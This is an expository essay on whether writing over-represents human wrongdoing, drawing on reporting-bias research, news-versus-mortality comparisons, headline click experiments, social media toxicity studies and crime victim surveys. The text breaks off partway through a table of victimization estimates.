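# Whether the written record over-represents human wrongdoing

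## What the question asks and how a skew can be measured

The written record is all surviving writing that someone can still read, including news, histories, archives, books and online text. It is the main evidence later readers have about how people behave. Few people have seen a murder, and nobody alive saw the sack of a medieval town, so opinions about such events rest on writing, and the writers chose what to record. The question is whether their choices make people seem worse or better than they are, or misrepresent the kinds of wrong they do.

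Wrongdoing means acts that harm or wrong others without justification, from lies and theft to murder and atrocity. People often disagree about which acts are justified. A pacifist counts killing in battle as wrongdoing, while others may not, and a slaveholder listing the wrongs on his own estate would have left out slavery itself. Any figure for the amount of wrongdoing in the world therefore depends on first deciding which acts count as wrong.

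The question also arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the first stage of their training, called pretraining, they learn to predict very large amounts of text, which is their main source of information about human conduct. One recent result suggests that a record full of crime need not produce a model that overpredicts bad motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares how people and a model completed a sentence about what Stephan, a potential whistleblower in a story, wanted. Across four versions of the story, people named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers. The model, a version of Gemma 4 12B with further training to follow instructions, did so in 0 to 1%. This is one small model and one story, and the further training may account for the gap, but the result is still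 a reason not to infer a model's picture of people directly from the contents of its training text.

### Frequency, tone and belief

People who complain that the news gives a bad picture of humanity tend to conflate three claims. The first, about frequency, is that wrongdoing makes up a larger share of the acts writers mention than of the acts that occur. The second, about tone, is that the language is negative. The third, about belief, is that readers come to think other people are worse than they are.

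A text's tone doesn't reliably show how often it describes wrongdoing. A chronicle that celebrates a conquest is cheerful but full of killing, while a diary from a cancer ward may be bleak without describing any wrongdoing. Even a large count of pleasant and unpleasant words therefore doesn't measure how much wrongdoing a text contains.

What readers believe is a separate question again, because they can correct for what they know about writers. Someone who understands that newspapers print the exceptional can read about a stabbing every morning and still think stabbings are rare. Some evidence suggests that many readers don't make this correction. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) cites a survey of American adults in which 33% of those who often followed local crime news were "extremely concerned" about crime affecting them or their family, against 10%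 of those who rarely did. That comparison can't show that reading causes the worry, since people in dangerous neighbourhoods have reason to worry and to follow crime news. The article's polling figures are harder to reconcile with readers making the correction. In 23 of 27 Gallup polls since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a lot over that period. They can hardly have been right that often, but the polls don't show what caused the mistake.

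### Why writing and events differ

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. The computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme introduced this sense of the term in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They were worried about programs that gather general knowledge by treating frequent statements as likely truths. One such program, Knext, extracted almost a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

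They trace the gap to two habits of communication. Writers leave out what they can expect readers to know, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule to be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers also prefer what interests people. So they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, and in the web text that Gordon and Van Durme examined, "murdered" appears more often than "hugged". Interest doesn't depend only on surprise. A report on a forest fire gives the number of deaths and burnt homes, even when these are predictable, because readers care about them, while an unusual scratch on somebody's arm goes unmentioned because nobody cares about it. Different genres, such as encyclopedias, novels and sports pages, also over-report different things.

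The record can be skewed even if writers have no special interest in wrongdoing. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash figures for 2006 with web text from about the same time. There were 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. On average, a plane crash got roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash. The figure is crude, since the text also covers foreign crashes, old crashes and crashes in films, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. Collecting more text does not fix the problem by itself. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that learn from captioned pictures, reports that captions rarely place a scene before or after another event, so only 0.2% of the data bears on reasoning about time.

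Negativity bias, by contrast, is a tendency in people to notice, remember, report or pass on bad things more than equally large good ones. It is one possible cause of reporting bias. Two reviews from 2001 are still the usual starting point.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed findings on moods, money, relationships, learning and first impressions, and concluded that a bad event affects people more than a good event of the same type. For example, losing $50 upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them, and in one diary study a bad day lowered well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect. They did not claim that bad experiences have the greater effect overall, since many good events can outweigh one bad one. They did not search the literature systematically but started from about 100 replies to a message on a psychologists'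 mailing list, which could have favoured striking results, although they also looked for exceptions and reported finding hardly any. They also describe a skew in psychology's own literature, where an earlier coding of more than 17,000 articles found that 69% of the coverage was of negative topics and 31% of positive ones. They prefer the explanation that young researchers with weak measures needed strong effects, which negative topics provided.

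Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), divide the tendency into four:

- Negative potency: a loss of $100 hurts more than a win of $100 pleases.
- Steeper gradients: dread of a bad event grows faster, as the event comes near, than attraction to a good one.
- Negativity dominance: suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. If both happen together and the result still feels bad, the negative part has dominated.
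- Greater differentiation: people have more words and finer distinctions for bad things, such as kinds of pain, than for good ones.

Dominance matters most for moral verdicts. Rozin and Royzman report a survey in which a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his own life each time, to be forgiven for one killing. The median answer was 25.

Psychologists still disagree about why bad things weigh more. Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021), in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, point out that negative information is rarer and more varied than positive information, and that rare things stand out whether they are good or bad. One way to test this is evaluative conditioning, in which a neutral shape becomes more or less likeable because it appears beside a pleasant or unpleasant picture. These experiments usually show equal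 numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed earlier ones and found no negativity bias. They then varied the numbers in experiments with a total of 785 participants. According to *Negativity Bias*, an article about the work in the magazine In-Mind, one group saw four shapes with pleasant pictures and one with an unpleasant picture, and the other group saw the reverse. In both groups, the rarer kind of picture had the stronger effect.

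That looks like the exception that earlier reviewers had failed to find, but it concerns shapes and pictures of animals, which are very different from murder. Rozin and Royzman had already objected that rarity alone can't explain the asymmetry, because heroic acts are surely as rare as terrible ones, yet a single rescue rarely makes up for a killing. In a meta-analysis, *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues also find that bad encounters between social groups have more effect than good ones, especially where people can avoid further contact. Rarity probably explains part of the asymmetry but not all of it, and it explains least in moral judgement.

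If writers choose events because they are rare, the written record should over-represent rescues and sacrifices as well as murders, and under-represent both petty lies and everyday decency. If they choose events because they are bad, it should over-represent murders but not rescues.

### The representation ratio

To put a number on a skew, one compares two shares:

**representation ratio = an act's share of mentions in text ÷ its share of real events**

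A value above 1 means the text over-represents the act, and a value below 1 means the text under-represents it. The share of real events is the act's base rate, which is how common the act is in the whole population.

In an invented population of 1,000 acts, 20 are wrong, so the base rate of wrongdoing is 2%. Writers record half of the wrong acts and 1% of the others, and mention each recorded act once. The text then mentions 10 wrong acts and, on average, 9.8 others. Wrongdoing makes up about 51% of the mentions, and the representation ratio is about 25. A reader who took the text for a fair sample would think that about half of all acts are wrong.

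A reader who knows the reporting rates can undo the distortion. Ten recorded wrongs at a rate of one half stand for 20 real ones, 9.8 other acts at a rate of 1% stand for 980, and 20 out of 1,000 is 2%. In fact the reader needs only the proportion between the two rates:

**true odds of wrongdoing = odds in the text × (reporting rate of other acts ÷ reporting rate of wrong acts)**

The odds that an act in the text is wrong are 10 to 9.8. A wrong act is 50 times as likely as another act to reach the page, so dividing by 50 gives the odds among all acts, which are 20 to 980.

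The ratio depends on how rare wrongdoing is as well as on writers' habits. If half of all acts were wrong and the reporting rates stayed the same, wrongdoing would fill 98% of the text, but the ratio would be a little under 2, because a share of one half can't more than double.

Now suppose that 60 of the 1,000 acts were wrong, and that nobody ever recorded 50 of them.

| Invented case | Wrong acts | Wrong acts in the text | Other acts in the text | Wrongdoing as share of text | Ratio |
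|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong acts, half recorded | 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 51% | 25 |
| 60 wrong acts, 50 never recorded | 60 | 10 | 9.4 | 52% | 9 |

The two texts are almost the same. A reader who still assumes that half of all wrongs are recorded will again estimate 2%, although the true figure is now 6%, and nothing in the text will correct the mistake. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would omit the same acts. Text alone therefore cannot show whether it overstates wrongdoing, or by how much. Mentions provide only the numerator of the fraction, so the denominator has to come from evidence outside the text.

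Such evidence exists for deaths. Our World in Data compared American death statistics for 2023 with articles in the New York Times, across 15 causes that cover 76% of deaths. Homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Results for the Washington Post and Fox News were similar. Nieman Lab (2019) reported an earlier calculation by a student, Owen Shen, that used other sources and years and found ratios of about 31 for homicide and 3,900 for terrorism. The homicide ratios are close, but the terrorism ratios differ widely, which is unsurprising because the later one is based on 16 deaths and another 16 would have halved it.

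These ratios also depend on what is counted on each side. Acisu (2025) explains in the methodology of *Does the news reflect what we die from?* that an article had to contain the relevant keywords more than once, and that a check on over 200 American outlets gave broadly similar shares. But the keywords for homicide include "assault" and "domestic violence", so an article about an assault that killed no one can count as coverage of homicide. The coverage of terrorism includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the deaths from terrorism are only those in the United States. Both choices raise the ratios. They make sense for the article's purpose, which is to compare attention with causes of death, but a ratio of 43 doesn't measure how much the news exaggerates how murderous Americans are. Measuring that would require comparing homicide with the other things people do to each other,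 most of which no office records.

### Where the views part

There are three competing views about what the missing numbers would show. The first is that writers choose shocking and exceptional events, so the record overstates wrongdoing. The second is that wrongdoers hide what they do and many victims never get to write, so the record leaves out most wrongdoing, including what criminologists call the dark figure, the crime that never reaches official records. The third is that written language as a whole leans towards the pleasant, since pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones. All three can be partly true, because a record may exaggerate how common murder is, omit most lies and still use more pleasant words than unpleasant ones.

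Where they conflict, the answer depends largely on how people behave when they are observed directly rather than read about. It also depends largely on what is counted. An atrocity may be one event with a few hundred perpetrators and a hundred thousand dead, which looks rare if one counts acts or wrongdoers and enormous if one counts harm. Two further questions are whether language models pick up whatever skew there is, and what judgment of humanity this kind of evidence can support.

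## The view that the record overstates wrongdoing

People who think the record overstates wrongdoing usually start from what writers leave out. Most people get through most days without robbing or hitting anyone, and nobody writes that down, but a killing produces a police file, a trial, newspaper stories and sometimes a book. Someone who knew humanity only from written records would read about far more killers than they would meet by living among people. Writers have made this argument about history, news and, more recently, the internet, and the evidence is much better for news than for history.

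### Gandhi on what history leaves out

Gandhi's *Indian Home Rule* (1909), better known by its Gujarati title, *Hind Swaraj*, contains a famous version of the argument about history. The book is a dialogue between an impatient nationalist and a newspaper editor who gives Gandhi's views. In the chapter on passive resistance, the nationalist asks for historical evidence that "soul-force" has ever succeeded. Gandhi used this term for disobeying an unjust command and accepting the punishment, without harming anyone. The nationalist knows of no nation that rose this way, and he thinks that only physical punishment stops wrongdoers.

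The editor replies that histories of kings and emperors are the wrong place to look for evidence of soul-force, just as a tin mine is the wrong place to look for silver. The Gujarati word for history means "it so happened", and history in that sense is full of such evidence. If two brothers quarrel and make peace after one of them repents, nobody takes any notice. If they take up arms or go to court instead, the press reports it, the neighbours talk about it, and it may go down in history. Gandhi thinks the same holds for nations, hundreds of which live in peace without any historian remarking on it. He concludes that written history is "a record of every interruption of the even working of the force of love".

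Hegel had said something similar in his lectures on the philosophy of history, where he called periods of happiness the blank pages of world history. But he thought that conflict moves history forward, so a historian who skipped the happy periods missed nothing important, whereas Gandhi thought such a historian missed most of what people do.

Gandhi's example supports part of his conclusion. Historians and journalists do pass over brothers who reconcile, but they also pass over the quarrel. If one brother cheated the other before repenting, the record omits that wrong as well as the reconciliation. A father who beats his family for thirty years leaves no more trace than a kind one if nobody goes to the police. Gandhi treats the absence of a record as a sign of peace, but it may equally result from wrongs that nobody challenged.

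He also argues that if wars were all that had ever happened, nobody would be left alive, so the number of people living shows that the world rests on love and not on arms. But that number shows only that people haven't killed one another faster than they have had children, which is a low standard of conduct. Populations have grown under slavery and under tyrants, and people who obey out of fear stay alive too.

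Gandhi admits that peoples whom others attack can disappear. His example is the natives of Australia, of whom, he says, the intruders left hardly a man alive. He was wrong about that, since Aboriginal Australians survived, but the admission still damages his argument from survival, because a people that had been wiped out would not be there to count against it.

Gandhi's own historical example comes from memory. The villagers of a small principality were offended by an order from their prince and began to move out, so the prince apologised and withdrew it. Gandhi names neither the place nor the year. We would expect those details to be missing if he is right about what gets written down, but without them nobody can check the story. His theory explains why histories would lack evidence of peaceful conduct, but that lack isn't proof that the conduct took place. Proving that requires observations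 of how ordinary people behave.

### Why the news is made of exceptions

G. K. Chesterton, himself a journalist, complained in his novel *The Ball and the Cross* that journalism's picture of modern life has to be made entirely of exceptions. Newspaper posters announce that a man has fallen off a scaffolding but never that a man has not fallen off one, though Chesterton thought the second fact more remarkable.

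Hannah Ritchie, who worked on the comparison of deaths and news coverage at Our World in Data, holds this view today. UnHerd quotes her as saying that because news concentrates on the unusual and the sudden, "we think the world is much worse than it is". She and her colleagues explain the selection partly by novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today, whereas each murder is a new story with a name and a face. Readers prefer such stories, so publishers supply them to attract readers. The researchers don't think this appetite is modern, and they point to the popularity of crime dramas and true-crime podcasts. But they say updates now arrive almost continuously and from a much larger area.

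The larger the area a newspaper covers, the more often it can report murders, even if no town has become less safe. Suppose that a town has one murder a year. Its own newspaper can print a murder story once a year, but a newspaper that draws on 365 such towns can print a new one every day. A reader who still thinks of the news as coming from somewhere like home will conclude that murder has become a daily event.

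The New York Times ratios of 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism come from their 2025 study. The researchers took the twelve leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, added homicide, overdoses and terrorism, and counted the articles about each in Media Cloud, a searchable database of online news. Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Fox News wrote somewhat more about homicide and the New York Times somewhat more about terrorism, but these differences were small compared with the gap between any outlet's coverage and the death statistics. Political slant is therefore unlikely to explain most of the skew.

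The overall pattern doesn't seem to depend on small errors. Three days after publication, the researchers corrected a double count of overdose deaths, which lowered accidents from 9.5% of deaths to 7.8% and changed little else. They also tried a looser rule that accepted articles with a single mention of a cause. According to Our World in Data's methodology, the stricter rule often removed at least half of the articles, mainly obituaries and passing references, but the results didn't differ much between the two rules.

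The article doesn't dwell on accidents, but they suggest that editors give special weight to deaths that one person inflicts on another. A car crash is as sudden as a murder and also has identifiable victims, but usually nobody intended it. If newspapers simply favoured sudden deaths, they should over-represent accidents as well. Accidents received 9.7% of the coverage in the New York Times and caused 7.8% of the deaths, a ratio of about 1.2. Overdoses are also sudden, yet in the 2019 edition of the comparison Our World in Data found that the press under-represented them sevenfold.

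However, the gap between 1.2 and 43 is probably overstated. The search terms for accidents cover crashes, drownings and fires but omit falls, a common cause of accidental death, and the terms for homicide include nonfatal assaults. Better matched searches would bring the two figures closer, but only a very large error would explain the whole gap.

### Crime news against police figures

Nobody keeps statistics on kindness, so researchers who want to compare killing with other human behavior have mostly compared it with other crimes.

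In *Violent Crime And Media Coverage In One City*, O'Hear (2020) collected a year of crime stories from a daily newspaper and an online news site in a mid-sized American city. Both sources over-represented violent crime relative to actual crime rates, and homicide relative to other violent crime. Homicides made up 61% of the coverage in one source and 27% in the other. Since both covered the same city in the same year, the difference must come from the journalists. Both sources rarely gave information that put an offence in context or humanized the offender.

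A British comparison found something similar for sexual offences. ReviseSociology's *The Exaggeration of Violent and Sexual Crimes in the Media* (2021), an article on a teaching site, summarises work by Harper and Hogue in which sex offences made up 20% of the crimes that the media reported and 2% of all crimes, a representation ratio of 10. The 2% may be too low, because many victims of sexual offences never go to the police. If they stay silent more often than victims of other crimes, such as burglary, then sexual offences are more than 2% of crime and the media exaggerate them less than tenfold.

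Police figures also depend on where the police are. NCJA's *Critics Say Media Focus on Street Crime, Downplay Many Violations* describes a report noting that small fights between pupils are often recorded as crimes in public schools with their own police officers, while private schools rarely report similar fights to the police. A newspaper whose coverage matched police statistics exactly could therefore still misrepresent who fights.

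These studies show that crime news makes the typical crime look more violent than it is, which is a narrower claim than the one people usually draw from them. A newspaper that printed a thousand shoplifting cases for every murder would be closer to the police figures, but it would hardly raise its readers' opinion of humanity. Crime figures can't show whether the news also has too much crime in it compared with honest dealing.

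It is also unclear how much the skew affects readers' beliefs. *Crime, Crime News, and Crime Views* (1984) compares police records, news coverage and public opinion in New Orleans over three months of 1978. Residents' ideas about which crimes were common resembled the mix of crimes in newspapers, but not on television. Their ideas about how crime was changing matched neither police records nor news coverage. If residents learned about crime from newspapers, their ideas would probably show this resemblance, but the resemblance doesn't establish that they did. O'Hear considers the effect of such coverage on public attitudes unclear.

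### What headline experiments show about readers

Publishers often defend their choices by saying that readers want bad news. One way to test this claim is to show different people different headlines for the same story. Upworthy, a website that became famous for its catchy headlines, ran tens of thousands of these tests for its own purposes. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one at random.

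Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which had produced about 2.8 million clicks. They submitted their analysis plan for review before they had access to the data for the main test, so they could not choose whichever method gave the best result. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

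These are relative changes in a low click rate, which averaged 1.39%. If 100,000 people saw a headline, about 1,390 would click on it, and one more negative word would bring in about 32 more. No reader would notice so small a difference, but an editor who tests every headline and keeps the version with the most clicks will drift towards more negative wording even without preferring it.

Some individual tests show far larger differences. In one, 0.92% of readers clicked on a headline with a request to imagine being raped at work and having their own boss try to silence them, while 0.21% clicked on a headline for the same story with a request that people who support the troops give up twelve minutes. But the two headlines differ in much more than their negative words, so the average over thousands of tests is better evidence than one striking pair.

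The archive later turned out to have a fault. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who had published it, reports that another scientist noticed that in some tests one headline had been seen far more often than expected by chance. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It apparently served the same copy of a page to everybody until that copy expired, so visitors at a given time all saw the same headline. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) then published a formal correction advising researchers who study cause and effect to leave out all tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, a total of 7,004 tests or 22% of the archive.

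Robertson and her colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. According to Matias, so did a separate team that had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and had also found that negative emotion words attract clicks. The fault therefore doesn't explain the finding. But both teams used the same archive, so their agreement doesn't show whether readers of other sites respond the same way. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the work to 43,932 headlines and to words that make readers think of the groups they belong to.

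Every test compared headlines for the same story, so the result can't be due to bad events being more important than good ones. Using the same story is also the main limitation here, because the experiments tested tone and can't show whether readers prefer stories about wrongdoing. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which could describe a disappointing film as well as a crime. Even in tone, Upworthy's headlines were less negative than the clicks would suggest, since 2.83% of their words were positive and 2.62% were negative.

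### Murders and hugs on the web

News is a small part of what people write, but murder is also mentioned more often than some everyday acts in a much wider range of text. In a collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, Gordon and Van Durme counted 2,843,529 uses of "murdered" and 610,040 of "hugged". They counted 725,034 uses of "breathed", although everyone breathes constantly.

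A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the distortion. If only one American in ten hugs somebody on a given day, that makes about 12 billion hugs a year. Homicide was less than 1% of the deaths in the study by Our World in Data, which means fewer than 24,000 in 2023, or at least half a million hugs for each homicide. The web text has nearly five mentions of murder for each mention of a hug. On these assumptions, a murder gets more than two million times as many mentions as a hug. The web text is older than the deaths and comes from many countries, and the number of hugs is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the guess were a thousand times too high.

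The comparison needs some care, because much of the writing about murder is fiction, repeats the same case, or concerns people who died centuries ago. The counts also change with the method. When Gordon and Van Durme ran the program Knext on a different collection, it extracted 16,890 statements that a person may murder and 11,453 that a person may hug. Murder's lead over hugging shrank from nearly five to one to about one and a half to one, partly because the program threw out statements about murder that named no victim.

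Other counts in the same paper don't fit the idea that writers simply favour the bad. "Laughed" appears 3,904,519 times, far more often than "murdered". Most races have more losers than winners, yet "won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race". People write about winning an Academy Award over three times as often as about being nominated for one, although there are far more nominees than winners. In these cases the text over-represents success, and someone who learned about races only from the web would think that most entrants win. But "was late" appears about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

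These words all describe things a reader would want to hear about. Murder is an extreme case because it is both rare and terrible. The web counts are therefore good evidence that text exaggerates how often murder happens compared with affection. They are poor evidence about smaller wrongs, such as broken promises, which make up most wrongdoing but interest readers about as little as hugs do.

### How many people write the hostile posts

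On social media, ordinary people write for themselves and no editor chooses among them, but some write far more than others. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared people's beliefs about hostile posters with data from the platforms. On the discussion site Reddit, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and those accounts produced a third of all content on the site. An average account in this group therefore wrote about 16 times as much as an average account outside it.

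The 1,090 Americans in the three studies guessed, on average, that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a toxic comment. They also thought that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when earlier research had found 8.5%. A misunderstanding of "toxic" doesn't explain the Reddit guesses. In the second study, 185 participants first sorted sample comments into toxic and harmless, and they were very good at predicting how the researchers' software had classified the comments. All but eight still overestimated the share of accounts that had posted toxic ones.

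The low figure for Reddit depends heavily on the definition. The software scores a comment by the share of people who would find it severely toxic, and 3.1% is the result when that share has to reach 90%. Lee and colleagues recalculated it for looser definitions:

| Share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
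| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

Under the loosest definition, a third of accounts had at some point written something that half of all people would find severely toxic. By that measure, the public's guess of 41% is only moderately too high. The participants had read the strict definition, so they were still wrong, but saying that "hardly anyone is hostile online" understates the hostility in the data.

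The way accounts are classified may also explain part of the finding that hostile accounts are busier. A single toxic comment puts an account in the toxic group for good, and someone who writes a thousand comments has a thousand chances to post one. The third of Reddit's content that comes from these accounts includes all their comments, toxic or not.

It isn't certain that reading hostile posts causes the overestimate. People who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media generally, didn't guess better or worse than others. If exposure were responsible, heavy users would probably be further off. As another explanation, Lee and colleagues mention that people overestimate the size of nearly all small groups because, when unsure, they move their guesses towards the middle of the scale. The same habit would make people overestimate the share of left-handed vegetarians, an error that media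 exposure wouldn't explain.

In the third study, 611 participants read either a short text that gave the real numbers or a history of Reddit. Those who read the numbers felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens. The text had also told them that most people never share toxic content, so some of them may have repeated what they had read. Their cynicism and general trust in people didn't change. Correcting one false belief about Reddit evidently does little to change a person's view of human nature, which suggests that the view is based on more than Reddit.

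These results concern a different distortion from the one in newspapers. A newspaper report is separate from the assault it describes, so newspapers can print too many or too few such reports. A hostile post is itself the wrong, and it enters the record when someone writes it. Leaving aside deleted posts, the archive doesn't contain more hostile posts than people wrote. Readers go wrong when they treat posts as a sample of people and assume that a thousand insults came from a thousand different users. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 review, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, by Claire Robertson and two co-authors, to support the idea that people mistake such posts for the views of the public. Platforms may add to the problem by pushing negative posts up the screen, which changes what people see but not what the archive contains.

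### Does heavy coverage show that wrongdoing is rare?

Some defenders of this view go further and argue that crime coverage proves most people behave well. News covers exceptions, they say, so murder must be exceptional if it makes the news. If everyone committed murder, the news would cover the people who didn't.

There is something in this. An event on the front page must have seemed unusual to the editor who put it there, and a country where a single stabbing leads the evening news probably doesn't have many stabbings. As a general rule, however, the inference fails. How much coverage a kind of wrong receives depends on two quantities:

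**total coverage = number of events × coverage per event**

Suppose some crime becomes a hundred times as common. If editors respond by giving each case a tenth of the space, total coverage rises tenfold. If they give each case a hundredth, the total stays the same, and a reader can't use it to judge how common the crime is. The total falls only if they cut the space per case by more than a hundredfold, and only then would heavy coverage be a sign that the crime is rare.

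The American figures on deaths provide a test of whether heavy coverage is a sign of rarity. Terrorism killed 16 of the roughly 2.35 million people in the comparison, and its share of New York Times coverage was 18,000 times its share of deaths, or about 12%. Homicide and terrorism together filled more than half of the coverage, so homicide must have had at least three times as much as terrorism. It also killed more than a thousand times as many people. Editors therefore gave each homicide far less space than each death from terrorism, as the argument predicts, but homicide still received more coverage in total. Anyone who took heavy coverage as a sign of rarity would wrongly conclude that homicide was rarer than terrorism.

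Comparisons between places don't help the argument either. ReviseSociology describes an analysis of 32 million tweets from 17 Latin American countries, collected over 70 days in 2017. About 15 in every 1,000 concerned crime. The researchers found no correlation between crime tweets and the underlying crime rate, so countries with fewer murders did not tend to have either more crime tweets or fewer. The tweets also showed the familiar preference for violent and sexual crime, although no newsroom had chosen their subjects.

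Coverage also depends on who the victim is. Baltimore had 222 homicides in 2010. Schildkraut (2011) found that the Baltimore Sun, the city's largest newspaper, discussed 165 of them and never mentioned the other 57. The Sun treated the cases that differed most from a "normal" homicide as the most newsworthy. So even though newspapers heavily over-report murder, they cover the most ordinary murders least.

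American newspapers have tended to give more coverage to homicides with female, child or elderly victims, and to those in wealthier neighbourhoods. They have given less to Black and Hispanic victims and to people killed by a partner or someone else close to them. Rarity may account for some of this, because killings are less common in rich neighbourhoods. But a reader who sees little about a certain kind of killing can't tell whether editors thought it too common to mention or thought their audience wouldn't care about the victim. Distance also reduces coverage. When Our World in Data repeated its comparison using worldwide deaths, it found that malaria and tuberculosis received almost no coverage in the American press, even though a death from malaria would be unusual to most of its readers.

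Wrongs that nobody brings to a reporter's attention get little coverage, however unusual they are. NCJA lists wage theft, housing discrimination, price fixing, tax evasion and illegal chemical emissions among violations that affect millions of people each year and attract far less coverage than street crime. The police don't routinely track them, and most news outlets have no reporter assigned to them. A price-fixing cartel is surely more unusual than a mugging, but a crime reporter who gets his stories from the police is more likely to hear about the mugging.

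The slogan that common things aren't news applies to common wrongs as much as to common decency, which people who use it tend to overlook. An employer who underpays every worker by an hour each week is not news, for much the same reason that an honest employer isn't. If the slogan were strictly true, the wrongs missing from newspapers would be the ones people commit most often, and readers could not tell from the news whether most employers were honest or routinely underpaid their workers.

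### The objection that news was never meant to be a sample

Many journalists would find the comparison irrelevant. A newspaper's job is to tell people what has happened since yesterday and what they might need to act on, and a paper that gave heart disease 29% of its space would be dull and useless. A murder may also deserve more attention than an equally tragic heart attack, because someone has to catch the murderer and a court has to decide what to do with him. On this view, a ratio of 43 is not a fault, because it follows from what newspapers are for.

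Our World in Data concedes most of this. It doesn't want coverage to match the causes of death, though it would like coverage to be less skewed. It admits that its own publications don't match the scale of the world's problems, and it expects that a newspaper that constantly covered kidney failure would soon go out of business. It is concerned with how readers use the news. It cites a survey in which more than 80% of people, including Americans and Germans, gave keeping up with events as a reason for following the news. In another survey, 46% of Americans said the news makes them feel informed often or extremely often, and 43% said it sometimes does.

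The objection works as a defence of editors, but it doesn't count against the view that the record overstates wrongdoing. A reporter who writes a true story about a murder has not claimed that murder is common, and if readers draw that conclusion, the mistake is at least partly theirs. This explains why the overstatement happens and why no one need be ashamed of it. Similarly, a doctor who estimated the health of a city from accurate hospital records would still greatly overestimate how many people were ill.

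This defence also weakens with time. Someone who reads today's paper can weigh the murder on page one against his own experience of walking past several hundred people who didn't attack him. A historian who reads the same paper in two hundred years won't have that experience, and will need another source to find out how many people got home safely.

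## The view that the record leaves most wrongdoing out

A historian reading today's newspaper in two hundred years also won't be able to tell how many wrongs it left out. People who steal, beat or torture usually try to keep it quiet, and the people they harm often can't write, can't get into print or don't expect anyone to believe them. If that is typical, the record under-represents wrongdoing. It may be full of murders, but most wrongs aren't murders and may never be written down.

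The record can omit wrongdoing in at least four ways. Wrongdoers may hide what they did, or powerful people may control what others write down and keep. Writers may think the act normal, or the harm may be too slow and ordinary to make a story. The evidence is strongest for concealment, because researchers can ask the victims.

### The dark figure of crime

Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, define the dark figure as events that count as crimes by some standard but are missing from a given agency's statistics. Its size therefore depends on the agency. If a hospital treats an assault victim and the police never hear about the assault, it is missing from police files but not from the hospital's.

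Victim surveys estimate the dark figure, the crime missing from police records, by questioning people directly. Interviewers take a random sample of households, ask each person whether anyone attacked, robbed or stole from them during a recent period, and then ask whether the police found out. Statisticians scale the answers up to the whole population. The method can't cover homicide because the victims can't be interviewed. *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (Biderman, 1967) describes early surveys of this kind, which a presidential crime commission ordered in the United States. Being a victim is rare and usually not very memorable, so the main difficulties were that interviewers needed enormous samples to find enough victims and missed incidents that people had forgotten.

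*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the latest American survey with figures on reporting, estimates that Americans aged 12 or older suffered 6.7 million violent crimes in 2024, including threats and attempts. The police learned of about 48% of these crimes, 30% of property crimes, and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims may keep quiet because they fear reprisals, don't want to get the offender into trouble, doubt that the police would help, or think the matter is private or trivial.

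The 24% figure may be unreliable. The same survey gave 46% for the year before, while the figure for robbery rose from 42% to 73%. Victims are unlikely to have changed their reporting habits so much in a year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, split its sample in 2024 to test a new questionnaire, so the 2024 figures come from about half the usual number of households. Very few people in any sample have recently been raped, which makes the figure for rape less certain still.

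The other half of the sample answered the new questions. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives those results, so readers can compare two estimates of the same crimes in the same year.

| Crime in 2024 | Share the police learned of | Estimate from old questions | Estimate from new questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 24% | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% |
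| Simple assault | 40% | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 41% | 1,609,650 | 1,868,170 | +16% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% |
| Robbery | 73% | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | 841,120 | 1,190,520 | +42% |

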